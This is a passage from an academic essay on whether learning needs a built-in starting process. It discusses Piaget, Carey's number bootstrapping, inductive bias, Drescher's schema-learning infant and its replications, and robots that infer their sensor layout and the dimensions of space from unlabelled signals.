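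Piaget also objected to innate categories of thought. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had described them as working hypotheses produced by mutation and selection. Piaget replied that such products of chance could never explain why 2 + 2 = 4 seems necessary. In Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*, the published record of the debate, the psychologist Norbert Bischof answers that this confuses how a thought feels with how well it fits the world. A category could be provisional in Lorenz's sense and still feel inescapable to anyone who thinks with it. Bischof's point seems right. It removes one reason to rule out innate knowledge, but it isn't evidence for innate knowledge.

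At Royaumont, Papert expected AI to affect the argument in two opposite ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, he suggests that with more powerful learning mechanisms, fewer things would have to be innate. But he adds that understanding such mechanisms might also reveal unsuspected structures that could act as "seeds" if they were innate.

What Piaget's reply lacks is an account of how coordinated actions turn into concepts. Carey, a developmental psychologist, offers a detailed account of one such change, although she starts from a much richer infant than Piaget's. She accepts a version of core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants are born with some basic concepts, and tries to explain how children get from there to whole numbers. By her account young children have three resources, none of which can represent the number seven:

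- a sense of approximate quantity, which can't tell 10 from 11;
- a memory for individual objects, which holds no more than three in infancy;
- the grammar of words such as "a", "some" and "all".

Shortly after their second birthday, many American children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means first, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". Carey suggests that they attach each word to a remembered set of the right size and apply it to any set that matches item for item. Eventually they notice that counting three objects always ends on "three", the word they already use for a set of that size. They then match moving to the next word in the list with adding one object to a set, and conclude that each word stands for one more than the word before. Carey calls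 this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

Critics say that this is circular. Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, argues that the analogy can produce the concept of number only in a mind that can already express it. Rips and colleagues (2006) concentrate on the final step. The child's evidence covers only the first few words, and it also fits a list that starts again at "one" after "ten", like the hours on a clock. The child must interpret "next" in the right way to reach the ordinary numbers. They argue that a child who is already restricted to that interpretation does not need the bootstrap.

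Carey describes a computer program by Piantadosi and colleagues that starts with concepts for very small sets, an ordered list of number words and a general logical language. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it finds a rule for counting any set up to ten. If the set has one member, the program answers "one". Otherwise it removes a member, applies the same rule to the rest, and answers with the next word in the list. The program learns this rule by ordinary hypothesis testing, as Fodor described. Carey objects that nobody has shown that toddlers have such a powerful logical language, but she accepts that if they do, learning to count doesn't increase what they can express.

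Rey and Rips are right that Carey's process can't choose the correct analogy without some prior restriction. This would damage her account only if she were trying to derive number concepts from a mind with no restrictions, which she never attempts. Her account explains how a concept becomes usable. Although the process is called bootstrapping, it has little to do with an algorithm for starting cognitive growth, because it operates in children who can already talk.

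### Can action produce meaning?

Nativists such as Fodor and Carey believe that infants start with concepts or principles, while empiricists believe that they start with something simpler, such as perceptual features, and build concepts out of those. Allen and Bickhard think that both groups wrongly assume that every representation comes from earlier ones, and that neither can explain where the first ones came from.

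Leaving the origin of the first representations to evolutionary biology, as Fodor and others do, doesn't solve the problem. If new representations can only be combinations of old ones, evolution couldn't have produced the first ones either. If evolution did produce them, through variation and selection, then something that wasn't a representation gave rise to one, and Allen and Bickhard ask why learning couldn't do the same. This is a good reply to the claim that such learning is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that one infant can do in two years what evolution did with vast populations over a very long time.

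They trace the problem to the idea that a representation is a code. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only to somebody who already knows both the dots and the letter. The rings of a tree correspond to its age, but the tree doesn't represent its age to itself. A thermostat responds to temperature without knowing anything about it. These correspondences are real, but their meaning comes from an observer, so adding more correspondences inside an agent won't give it meanings of its own.

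The philosopher Mark Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, starts with action. Suppose a robot's contact with a surface leaves it in internal state A, and that in state A its control system indicates that pushing forward will lead to state B. If the robot pushes and ends up in state C instead, the anticipation was wrong, and the robot can register the error without an observer to point it out. The anticipation is about the world in a minimal sense, because it holds only if the surface is of a suitable kind, but nothing in the robot has to represent surfaces beforehand. On Bickhard's account, a frog likewise flicks its tongue at pebbles as well as flies because it distinguishes only situations that allow flicking and eating from those that don't.

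This fills the gap in Piaget's reply better than anything he said at Royaumont. A Piagetian schema already contains an anticipation that can fail. Before Laurent had any concept of a rattle, he expected that moving his arm would shake the rattle. That expectation could be wrong, so it could have content. It is much less clear whether the same mechanism leads to concepts of numbers or absent objects. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) uses a simple neural example to make a related argument against Fodor, that richer structures can emerge through self-organisation without being combinations of old ones.

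Even if Bickhard is completely right, the robot's starting state is far from empty. The robot must be able to act, contact with different surfaces must leave it in different states, and something in it must change when an anticipation fails. None of these is a representation, but the robot needs all of them before it can learn its first representation.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Fodor's argument leaves open how a learner should choose among the hypotheses it can state. Here the case for something built in rests on a counting argument. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples. Mitchell argued that a learner without bias can't generalise.

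Take a robot with three switches, A, B and C, and a rattle that sounds for some settings of the switches and not for others. There are 2³ = 8 settings. Each can leave the rattle silent or make it sound, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The robot has tried five settings. The rattle stayed silent with every switch off, with only B on and with only C on. It sounded with only A on, and with A and C on. Of the 256 rules, these eight fit everything the robot has observed:

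| The rattle sounds when | B and C on | A and B on | All three on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on and B is off | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A is on, and B is off or C is on | Silent | Silent | Sounds |
| A is on, but not all three | Silent | Sounds | Silent |
| A is on | Silent | Sounds | Sounds |
| A is on and B is off, or only B and C are on | Sounds | Silent | Silent |
| A is on and B is off, or B and C are on | Sounds | Silent | Sounds |
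| A is on, or B and C are on, but not all three | Sounds | Sounds | Silent |
| A is on, or B and C are on | Sounds | Sounds | Sounds |

For each untried setting, four rules predict silence and four predict a sound. The split is always even because every rule that fits can be paired with another that differs only on that setting. A sixth trial would leave four rules, still split two against two on each remaining setting. A seventh would leave two, with different predictions for the eighth setting. A learner that treats all rules alike therefore knows the result for a setting only after trying it. With twenty switches, it would have to try more than a million settings.

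Now suppose the robot has a bias and considers only rules that depend on a single switch. "A is on" is the only such rule that fits, so the robot can predict all three untried settings. Riddle (1998) formally defines a learner's bias as a minimal set of assumptions which, added to the examples, would turn its guesses into deductions. Here the assumption is that only one switch matters, which the five trials don't prove.

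If the assumption is false and the rattle actually depends on A being on and B being off, the robot will get two of the three predictions wrong, and further trials will leave it with no rule that fits. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) identified this as a basic difficulty for programs with a fixed language of concepts. It is Fodor's paradox arising in a working program. They proposed a program that extends its own language when it gets stuck, but the program needs sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. Gordon and desJardins treat changing a bias as a search through a space of possible biases. That search needs a basis for preferring one bias to another, so learning can replace a particular bias but can't supply the first one.

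### How general can the bias be?

No-free-lunch theorems extend the counting argument to all learners. Averaged over every possible rule, no way of predicting untried cases beats any other. In the rattle example, any fixed set of three predictions gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight rules. The guess "A is on" gets all three right if it is the true rule and all three wrong if the fifth rule in the table is true.

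The no-free-lunch average does not show that a learner needs detailed knowledge of its world, because it is mostly an average over worlds in which nobody could learn anything. It gives every possible rule equal weight, and most rules have no pattern. If someone writes out the results of a rule as a string of silences and sounds, fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten binary digits shorter than the string itself.

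*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that produces the data. When the data have low complexity, a general preference for simple explanations is enough for learning. Suppose the robot halves the weight of a rule for every symbol needed to write it. The rule "A" has one symbol, so its weight is 1/2, and "A and not B" has four, so its weight is 1/16. The robot then favours the first rule by eight to one without any built-in knowledge of rattles, and it can still abandon that rule if the evidence goes against it.

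Simplicity depends on the language. If the robot's language had a single symbol for "A and not B", the two rules would be equally simple. The choice of language matters less as data accumulates, because a program of fixed length can translate from one general-purpose language to another. But an agent has hardly any data when it starts, so the choice matters most then. A designer who wants to build in as little as possible can leave out facts about objects and space, but still has to decide what counts as simple.

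### Does anything have to start the process?

Together these arguments strongly support the claim that something must be built in. The argument from induction is the most secure, since it rests on counting and applies equally to nativists, empiricists and Bickhard. It doesn't favour reflexes over concepts or concepts over reflexes, and a built-in preference for simplicity would be enough to meet its requirement.

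None of the arguments establishes the further claim that a separate process must start learning. A bias works the same way on the first example as on the thousandth. Likewise, in Bickhard's account, an adult makes and corrects anticipations just as a newborn does.

Fodor's and Mitchell's examples leave one gap, because the evidence in them arrives without any action, whereas the robot with the rattle has to press its switches to get any. But whatever makes the robot press them can be a permanent part of the agent, like the random element in Turing's child machine.

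A special start-up process would not remove the need for a bias either. It would need its own bias if it learned from its results, and if it only produced movements, the learning rule that used them would still need one.

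## Can an agent build Piaget's schemas from random actions?

If learning needs only a bias and a supply of movements, an agent that acts at random should be able to start learning without any special routine. Gary Drescher's simulated infant, a working program based on Piaget's account of infancy, comes close to testing this. Drescher described it in his thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), and MIT Press published a book version in 1991.

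Drescher had sketched the design almost ten years earlier in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (1980). He noted that Piaget described what assimilation and accommodation do but not how they do it, and proposed to engineer something that would do the same job. In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993), Ramstad rebuilt most of the program from Drescher's published descriptions, with Drescher's help where these were unclear, to find out whether the results came from Drescher's ideas or from undocumented details of the code.

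### From an empty schema to a prediction

The infant's senses consist of about 140 items, each either on or off. One is on when the hand is closed, for example, and another when something touches the mouth. A schema has three parts: a context (how certain items must be set beforehand), an action, and a result (how certain items should be set afterwards). The schema "hand ahead of mouth / hand back / touch at mouth" predicts that moving the hand back from that position will probably make something touch the mouth, but it doesn't determine whether to move the hand. Each schema also has a reliability record, the share of trials in which the result followed, with more weight on recent trials.

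The program starts with ten bare schemas, one for each action the infant can take. A bare schema has no context and no result, so it predicts nothing. But an empty context is always satisfied, so every action is available from the first step.

The program can't test every possible schema. In Ramstad's version there are 141 items, and a context can require each one to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁴¹ contexts, more than 10⁶⁷, for every action. Drescher's solution, marginal attribution, considers one item at a time and works in two steps:

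1. For each bare schema, the program compares how often an item switches on after the action with how often it switches on after other actions. It does the same for switching off. If the action makes enough difference, the program creates a new schema with that item as its result.
2. For each schema with a result, the program compares how often the schema succeeds when a given item is on beforehand with how often it succeeds when the item is off. If the item makes enough difference, the program creates another schema with that item added to the context.

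The second step can repeat, so contexts can grow to include several items. If several items qualify at once, the program picks the one that is on least often, because it is the most specific. The program never deletes a schema, so in this form of accommodation the old schema survives beside the improved one.

### The arithmetic of "hand back"

One example is the bare schema for the action "hand back", which moves the hand one square towards the body. The hand can move within a 3 by 3 block of squares in front of the body, and it touches the mouth in the middle square of the row nearest the body. The figures here assume an idealised version of Drescher's world, in which no objects get in the hand's way, moves off the edge of the block have no effect, and the infant chooses each of its ten actions equally often. Over 9,000 steps, the hand therefore starts about 1,000 steps in each square.

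In 8,000 of those steps nothing is touching the mouth at the start, so a touch could begin.

| Action | Times taken with the mouth untouched | Touch begins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand back | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Any other action | 7,200 | 200 | 2.8% |

The 100 touches after "hand back" occur when the hand starts one square ahead of the mouth. The other 200 occur when the hand slides in from the left or right. A touch is 4.5 times as likely to begin after "hand back" as after another action, so the program creates the schema "hand back / touch at mouth".

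This is a poor prediction. Of the 900 times the infant takes the action, something is touching the mouth afterwards only 200 times, or 22%. In half of those, the hand was already at the mouth and the body stopped it from moving. The program now looks for a context, and one item it checks is the sensor for "hand one square ahead of the mouth".

| Hand one square ahead of the mouth? | "Hand back" taken | Touch afterwards | Rate |
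|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| No | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |

The resulting schema, "hand ahead of mouth / hand back / touch at mouth", never fails in this idealised world. Drescher's program also built it.

The program doesn't store full tables like these. In Ramstad's version, each pairing of a schema with an item has a counter that gains 2 points for favourable evidence and loses 3 for unfavourable evidence. A new schema appears when the counter reaches its maximum of 15, so eight favourable trials in a row are enough. If a touch from the side counts against "hand back" after the fourth favourable trial, the score drops from 8 to 5, and it then takes five more to reach 15. Because losses are larger than gains, coincidences tend to cancel out. The counter also alternates between trials with the action (or context item) and trials without it, which stops a long run of one kind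 from distorting the comparison. A new context item therefore needs at least fifteen trials.

The program also ignores events that its schemas already account for. Once it has a reliable schema for reaching the mouth from the left, for example, touches from that direction no longer count against "hand back".

Marginal attribution has a strong inductive bias because it assumes that each relevant item makes some difference by itself. Suppose a rattle has two switches, A and B, each independently on half the time. If the rattle sounds only when both are on, it sounds half the time that A is on and never when A is off, so the program will find A and then B. But if it sounds when exactly one switch is on, it sounds half the time whether A is on or off, and the same is true of B. Neither switch makes a difference by itself, so playing with the rattle for longer won't help the program find them.

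### Objects that no sensor reports

When a toy is out of sight and out of reach, none of the infant's sensors can detect that it is still there. Drescher saw this problem in 1980. An item for "object in front of me" has to stay on even when no sensor detects the object, so it can't be a sensor item or a combination of them.

In Drescher's world, the schema "look at this spot / see the toy" succeeds only about a quarter of the time, because the toy moves among four neighbouring squares. No context made of sensor items makes the schema reliable. But the toy moves only once every 200 steps on average. If the infant saw it at that spot ten steps ago, and the toy is equally likely to move at any step, there is a 95% chance that it hasn't moved.

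The program therefore also records how often each schema succeeds when its previous trial succeeded. When a schema is unreliable overall but successes tend to follow successes, the program creates a synthetic item to stand for whatever hidden condition makes the schema work. A successful trial of the schema switches the item on, and a failed one switches it off. Other schemas can also set the item if they are reliable. If nothing sets it for as long as it usually stays in one state, it becomes "unknown". The program can use the item in other schemas as if it came from a sensor.

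Drescher (1987) emphasised in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* that these new elements are not logical combinations of old ones. They partly answer Fodor, because the program can acquire an item for the hidden toy without first stating a hypothesis about toys. It needs only a schema whose successes come in streaks. The answer is partial because the rule for creating such items is built in, and the items can stand only for conditions that affect schemas the program has already formed.

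The program also falls short of Piaget's permanent object. Guerin describes the synthetic item as an approximation to the concept of an object, in that the item is generally on when the object is present. The item doesn't represent what an object is or how one moves, and a toy that moves to the next square needs a different item.

### What Drescher's infant learned

The infant lives in a 7 by 7 grid, viewed from above. It has a body that stays still, one hand, an eye that sees a 5 by 5 window, and a mouth. Four of its actions move the hand, four shift the eye, and the other two close and open the hand. There are two toys, but only one is within reach.

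Of the 141 items in Ramstad's version, 80 represent visual details in the five squares at the centre of the window, and 25 indicate whether each square of the window contains anything. Another 18 give the position of the hand and the eye, and the last 18 cover touch, taste and the state of the hand.

The first schema Drescher's program built was "grasp / hand closed", which needs no context because the hand can close anywhere. The program then learned that grasping with an object at the fingertips leaves the hand holding something. It learned almost all the effects of moving the hand from one square to the next, and 17 of the 24 effects of shifting the eye between neighbouring positions. It also learned 55 of the 80 schemas that predict where in the window an image will move when the eye shifts.

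Reliable schemas can form chains, in which the result of one provides the context of the next. The program can package the many chains that lead to one result as a single new action, which Ramstad calls a goal-directed action. The new action gets its own bare schema, and marginal attribution starts again from that schema. With these actions, the infant could reach out and touch something it saw, look at something it touched, and bring its hand into view.

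It also formed synthetic items for things that could be touched or seen at particular places, and then connected the two kinds. If there was something to touch at a place, it predicted that looking there would show an object, and vice versa.

Ramstad judged that this progression closely matched Piaget's. The match is less impressive because part of the order follows from how the program works. It can't form a chain before it has the links, or connect two synthetic items before it has them. The content of the progression is better evidence, because the program's rules contain no reference to hands, eyes or toys.

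### Did random action do the job?

Drescher's published results came from single runs, and the infant's actions weren't purely random. The program alternated between pursuing states it valued and trying out recently created schemas. Ramstad removed both, so his version had no goals or values and chose one of the ten actions at random at every step. He ran it twenty times, for between 7,000 and 10,000 steps.

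Ramstad checked for twelve kinds of schema and found eleven. All twenty runs produced "grasp / hand closed", and eighteen produced the schema for picking up an object at the fingertips. Each run built roughly 80% of the schemas for moving the hand between squares. In the missing kind, the result reverses the context, as in "hand here / hand back / hand not here". However, Drescher's thesis and book define this kind differently, and Ramstad used the stricter definition.

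Nine runs also produced a schema that Ramstad had not expected, "hand open / grasp / hand closed". In this world, a closed hand reopens by itself after three steps, so grasping with an already closed hand occasionally leaves it open. The program detected this pattern from statistics alone.

Drescher's 1980 plan gave the infant built-in reflexes that turned its eye towards anything it saw. It also made seeing and touching things goals, to encourage the infant to do both. His later, full working program had no such reflexes, so we can compare starting states with and without them.

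| Part of the starting state | Drescher's 1980 plan | Drescher's program | Ramstad's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Two arms, two legs and an eye | One hand, an eye and a mouth | One hand, an eye and a mouth |
| Reflexes | Turning the eye towards an image | None | None |
| Drives | Seeing, touching and novelty | Valued states, and trying out new schemas | None |
| Learning rules | An early form of marginal attribution, compound actions and synthetic items | Marginal attribution, goal-directed actions and synthetic items | Marginal attribution, synthetic items and random choice of action |
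| Timetable | None | None | None |
| Knowledge | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Ramstad's version has no bootstrapping algorithm. The program chooses movements at random throughout, and marginal attribution treats early and late movements the same way. It starts with only the bare schemas, which are empty records rather than a process, and it keeps using them. This is good evidence that learning doesn't have to begin with a separate process or with reflexes, at least for an agent of this kind in a world this small.

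Ramstad sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories but could not test ten of them, because they depended on goal-directed actions, which Ramstad's program didn't run. The untested categories include touching what is seen and everything about persistent objects. Ramstad also left the synthetic items the program created out of the analysis. The results therefore show that random action is enough to learn the effects of single movements, but leave open whether it is enough to learn about objects.

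Random action already worked poorly for rarer events. The infant needs to learn that an image sometimes won't shift because the eye has reached the edge of its range. To get enough evidence, it has to choose the right action many times while the eye is at that edge and an object is in the right square. Three of the twenty runs produced no schemas of this kind.

A larger body would make this much worse. With ten actions and nine hand positions, there are 90 combinations, so a particular one comes up eight times in about 720 steps. With 100 actions and 1,000 positions, eight occurrences would take about 800,000 steps. At one action per second, that is more than nine days of continuous movement to collect the minimum evidence for a single schema.

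### Cost and ready-made inputs

The program is also slow. Every schema with a result has a counter for every item, so 3,600 schemas need about half a million counters. Each of Drescher's runs took about a day on a parallel computer with more than four thousand processors. Ramstad's version took just over two days on an ordinary workstation, and eighteen of the twenty runs ended early because they ran out of the space allowed for schemas or for combinations of items. Guerin quotes one researcher who called the program inordinately inefficient, and reports that another, Harold Chaput, criticized how it builds schemas. To reach a schema with five items in its context, the program has to add them one at a time, and it then keeps and updates all the intermediate versions.

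A faster computer would reduce the computing time but would not help with the inputs. The programmer decided what the program's items were. One of them, for example, is on when the hand is holding something, whatever that thing is. A real robot would first have to work out that gripping a ball and gripping a cup have something in common. Serov's objection that the programmer had to define the first situations, actions and results is only partly right. The labels in the examples above are for human readers. The program identifies its items only by number, and it had to discover which ones its actions affected.

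The same goes for vision. In Drescher's world, an object always produces the same pattern when it appears in the same place, because it can't rotate and there is no depth. Drescher admitted in 1980 to "considerable poetic license" in calling the system visual, and explained that he made the world simple to avoid the need for special feature processing. This simplicity also removes the need to determine when two slightly different stimuli count as the same, which was a problem with Serov's comparator.

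The program has no built-in knowledge that neighbouring squares are alike, so what it learns about an image in one part of the window doesn't carry over to the next. It has to learn the 80 schemas for moving images separately, although they all express the same regularity. A designer could spare it most of this work by building in some knowledge of space.

### Later schema learners

In a 2004 thesis, Chaput set out to reduce the computation that Drescher's mechanism needs. His constructivist learning architecture is a hierarchy of self-organising maps, which are neural networks in which neighbouring units respond to similar patterns. Each map has a fixed size, so possible schemas compete for space and their number can't grow without limit. The system can also form a schema with several items without first forming simpler versions. It learns schemas on one level until they are stable, stops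 updating them, and then looks for relationships among them on the next level. According to Guerin, it reproduced everything Drescher's mechanism could do in the same grid world.

The architecture follows the psychologist Leslie Cohen's principles of infant learning, which Johnston (2023) lists in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, a review of Piaget-inspired programs. Infants combine simple units into complex ones, prefer the most complex units they have, and fall back on simpler ones when those fail. Cohen's principles include an innate system for processing information, but it operates throughout development, which leaves no special role for a process that works only at the beginning.

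Chaput also tested the architecture on a robot that had to find objects and pick them up. Its vision system covered 60 degrees, divided into five sectors, and each sector had a sensor item that was on when the sector contained an object. If an object was just left of centre, the robot could turn left to bring it into the middle sector and then drive forward. But the turn often left the object slightly off centre within the middle sector, so it drifted to one side as the robot approached. The sensor items could not distinguish an object in the exact centre from one near the edge of the sector.

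The robot formed synthetic items that let it recognise the off-centre case from what had happened just before. It learned to turn twice at the start instead of stopping halfway to correct its direction. The hidden condition here came from the robot's coarse sensors, so synthetic items are useful for more than toys that move out of sight. The robot still received its objects ready-made, as items for "object in this sector".

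Holmes and Isbell connected synthetic items to the more general problem of acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, each action may change the state of the world, but the agent receives only an observation that several states may share. Chaput's robot had this problem when two positions of an object produced the same sensor reading. The agent can often tell such states apart by remembering what it did and saw earlier. Guerin reports Holmes and Isbell's insight that a synthetic item compactly stores the relevant part of that history.

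In 2006 they replaced synthetic items with looping prediction suffix trees. A prediction suffix tree works backwards from the most recent action and observation until it has enough history to predict what comes next. Suppose a toy is either on the left or absent, and an agent has been staring at a blank wall on the right. To predict what it will see on the left, the agent needs to go back to the last time it looked there, which could be three steps ago or three hundred. An ordinary tree would need a separate branch for each number of steps. A looping tree can stay small because it treats each look at the wall as irrelevant and returns to the same branch.

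Holmes and Isbell proved that some finite tree of this type makes perfect predictions for any deterministic world with a finite number of hidden states. In a deterministic world, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. They also gave an efficient way to learn the tree from experience. The proof doesn't cover Drescher's world, where the toys move at random, but it does show that hidden objects need no special treatment in principle, because to this kind of learner they are part of the history that matters for prediction.

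Filipo Perotto's Constructivist Anticipatory Learning Mechanism (CALM) is designed for worlds that are only partly deterministic. As Johnston describes it, CALM arranges its schemas in trees. The root covers a general situation and the branches cover more specific ones, so the program can fall back on a general schema when it has no specific one. It too creates synthetic elements for properties that its sensors can't detect. Each part of a schema is a list of signals marked true, false or undefined, so somebody has to divide the robot's experience into such signals before CALM can start.

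Olivier Georgeon's agents start with whole interactions, such as stepping forward successfully or stepping forward and bumping into a wall, rather than separate sensations and actions. The designer gives each interaction a fixed value, and the agent learns sequences that tend to lead to valued interactions. It doesn't have to assume that objects produce its signals. Its starting state therefore contains less of the designer's description of the world than Drescher's did, but the designer still supplies the list of interactions and a drive, which Ramstad's version didn't have.

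## Can a robot discover its own body and space from unlabelled signals?

Drescher's infant and the later schema learners needed somebody to divide up their experience. A real robot only receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors. If a program could work out for itself which numbers come from a camera and which drive a wheel, it could start learning in almost any body, without reflexes or a description of the world. That would make it a strong candidate for a general bootstrapping algorithm.

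### Grouping the sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, tested this on a simulated robot in a 6-by-4-metre room. Of its 29 sensors, 24 form a ring, each measuring the distance to the nearest object in its direction, up to one metre. One of these is broken and always reads 0.2. The other five sensors are a battery gauge and the four parts of a compass. Two motor signals set the speeds of the right and left treads, as on a tank. The learning program starts with only the information that 29 numbers come in, two go out, and nothing changes while both outgoing numbers are zero.

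The program starts with motor babbling, which means making random movements and recording the sensor readings. It picks a random pair of motor values, holds them for one second, then picks again. Picking new values every tenth of a second was a less efficient way to explore.

After five minutes the program has 3,000 readings from each sensor. It compares every pair of sensors, i and j, by their average difference:

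d(i, j) = average over time of |reading of i − reading of j|

Sensors that sit side by side usually give similar readings, so a small d suggests that two sensors are neighbours. Here is an invented example:

| Moment | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The distance from A to B is 0.075 and from A to C is 0.45, so B looks like A's neighbour and C doesn't.

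A second measure compares how often each sensor gives each value, regardless of when, which helps to separate different kinds of sensor. Two sensors count as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them is less than twice the difference between each one and its closest match. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring can fail this test, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them, so the program puts them in one group. It grouped all 23 working distance sensors together and left the broken one, the battery gauge and the four compass signals on their own.

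The program then looks for positions for the 23 sensors that reproduce the distances between them. An exact solution can take 22 dimensions, so the program stops adding dimensions when the next one would explain much less of the variation, which in this case was after two. The resulting map was a ring, with a gap where the broken sensor should be. The same method recovered the square grid of a very different simulated robot, a camera with 25 light sensors moving over a photograph of the Oregon coast.

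Unlike Drescher's program, this one finds out from its own data which sensors are neighbours, and everything it learns afterwards depends on this.

### From babbling to following walls

Once the sensors have positions, the program can measure how a pattern of readings moves across them. For two neighbouring sensors one unit apart, it calculates

motion = −(change in the reading over time) × (rise in the reading towards the neighbour)

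Suppose the reading rises by 0.2 from one sensor to its neighbour, and the first sensor's reading falls by 0.1 in one time step. The motion is then 0.02, and the positive sign means the pattern is moving towards the neighbour.

For a robot with two motor signals, 32 sample commands were enough for the program to find out how to turn and how to advance. The program averaged the motion that each command produced over 20 minutes of babbling. It then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few basic patterns that can be combined to approximate all the others. The strongest pattern was rotation and the second was forward movement. A third was not much weaker than the second, but no command came close to producing it, so the program dropped it. It kept the commands (−0.66, 0.74), which drives the treads in opposite directions, and (0.74, 0.68), which drives both forwards.

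The program next looks for something that these movements can control. It generates new quantities from the sensor readings, such as the smallest reading in a group, and tests whether turning and advancing change them predictably. Only one kind passed, the local minimum in the ring, which an observer would call the distance to a nearby wall. Turning leaves it unchanged. Advancing lowers it when the wall is ahead, raises it when the wall is behind, and has no effect when the wall is directly to one side.

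That was enough for two kinds of behaviour. In "homing", the robot drives until the distance reaches a target value. In "path-following", it advances with the wall at its side and makes a small turn whenever the distance drifts. The robot could follow walls even though nothing in the program refers to them. The program also named the sensor readings at each point where a behaviour ended, and each named set of readings is called a view. In a demonstration, a person drove the robot around a room by choosing among the learned behaviours, and the program identified 12 views. It stored its experience as triples of view, action and next view, which Pierce and Kuipers call schemas. These have the same three parts as Drescher's schemas, but the program built the contexts and actions itself.

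In a room with four obstacles, Pierce and Kuipers allowed more time: 20 minutes of babbling before the grouping, 40 before the layout and 60 before the motor analysis. In a T-shaped room, the program could keep its model of the body and only had to relearn the behaviours. The relearned behaviours then worked in an empty room without further learning.

The program failed in two other rooms. In a room half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often gave similar readings, so the program used four dimensions to represent the sensor ring. It also found three basic movements instead of two. In a circular room, the robot couldn't advance far without changing its distance to the curved wall, so the program found nothing it could reliably control. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 work as solving "a very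 restricted version of this problem".

### Counting the dimensions of space

A map of the sensors shows how the body is laid out, but not what kind of space the body moves in. In *Is there something out there?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal proposed a way for a brain with arbitrary wiring to work this out. Their method follows an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré published in 1895 and that *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2012) summarises. Poincaré argued that the notion of space comes from changes in sensation that happen while the agent is still, but that it can undo by moving. For example, turning the eyes restores the original image if a cup slides to the left, but no movement restores it if the cup changes colour.

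Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, in *Space Dimension Perception from the Multimodal Sensorimotor Flow*, write the calculation as

d = e + p − b

where p is the number of independent ways the senses vary when only the agent moves, e is the number when only the environment moves, and b is the number when both move. The changes that either one can produce are in both p and e, but b counts them only once, so the subtraction leaves exactly these.

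Imagine an eye that slides along a rail and has a pupil that opens and closes. Two lamps slide along a parallel rail. The eye can vary its input in two ways, so p = 2, and the lamps can vary it in two ways, so e = 2. But sliding the eye to the left has the same effect as sliding both lamps to the right, so together they can vary the input in only three ways, and b = 3 rather than 4. This gives d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is the number of dimensions in which the eye and lamps can move.

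Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, applied the method to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. Sixteen controls set the position and direction of the head, the direction of each eye, and the opening of each pupil and pair of eyelids. The pupil and eyelids of an eye both just change how much light gets in, so they count as one control, which leaves p = 14. Each light can move in three directions, so e = 9 × 3 = 27. Joining the two sets of variations gave b = 35, and so

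d = 27 + 14 − 35 = 6

Six is the correct answer for three-dimensional space, where a rigid body can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. In a flat world the answer would be three, for two shifts and one turn. The program also found motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, but it couldn't yet distinguish shifts from turns.

The wiring did not affect the result. The team mixed the rat's 90 sensory signals at random into 300 inputs, and mixed 300 outputs at random into the 16 controls. Pierce and Kuipers's grouping would probably fail on such inputs, because neighbouring sensors would no longer have separate inputs to compare.

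The rat's program needs different help. It depends on periods when only the rat moves and periods when only the lights move, and the simulation guaranteed both. An agent in an ordinary room could keep still and check whether its sensory input changed, but once it moved, it couldn't be sure that nothing else was moving too.

The calculation is also accurate only for very small movements. Laflaquière and colleagues got the right answer in simulation (6 + 9 − 12 = 3), but not with a real dummy head that had microphones in its ears. Tilting the head should have changed the sound along one dimension, but the program found two. When the head both tilted and rolled, it found three instead of two. They attribute the errors to movements that were too large for a method that treats every change as linear.

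Later work tries to recover more than the number of dimensions. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), a simulated arm with a retina at its end learned a map of the retina's possible placements. The map had the form of a plane combined with a circle, which matches a retina that can be anywhere on a flat surface and face in any direction. The method requires a rich enough environment. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018) explores whether spatial knowledge can come from an agent's predictions of its own sensations, and *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration* (2020) continues this research.

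### A robot dog learns to see movement

Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, moved Pierce and Kuipers's approach to a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog. They also replaced the average difference with the information metric:

d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about sensor X's reading when sensor Y's reading is known. The distance is zero if each reading completely determines the other.

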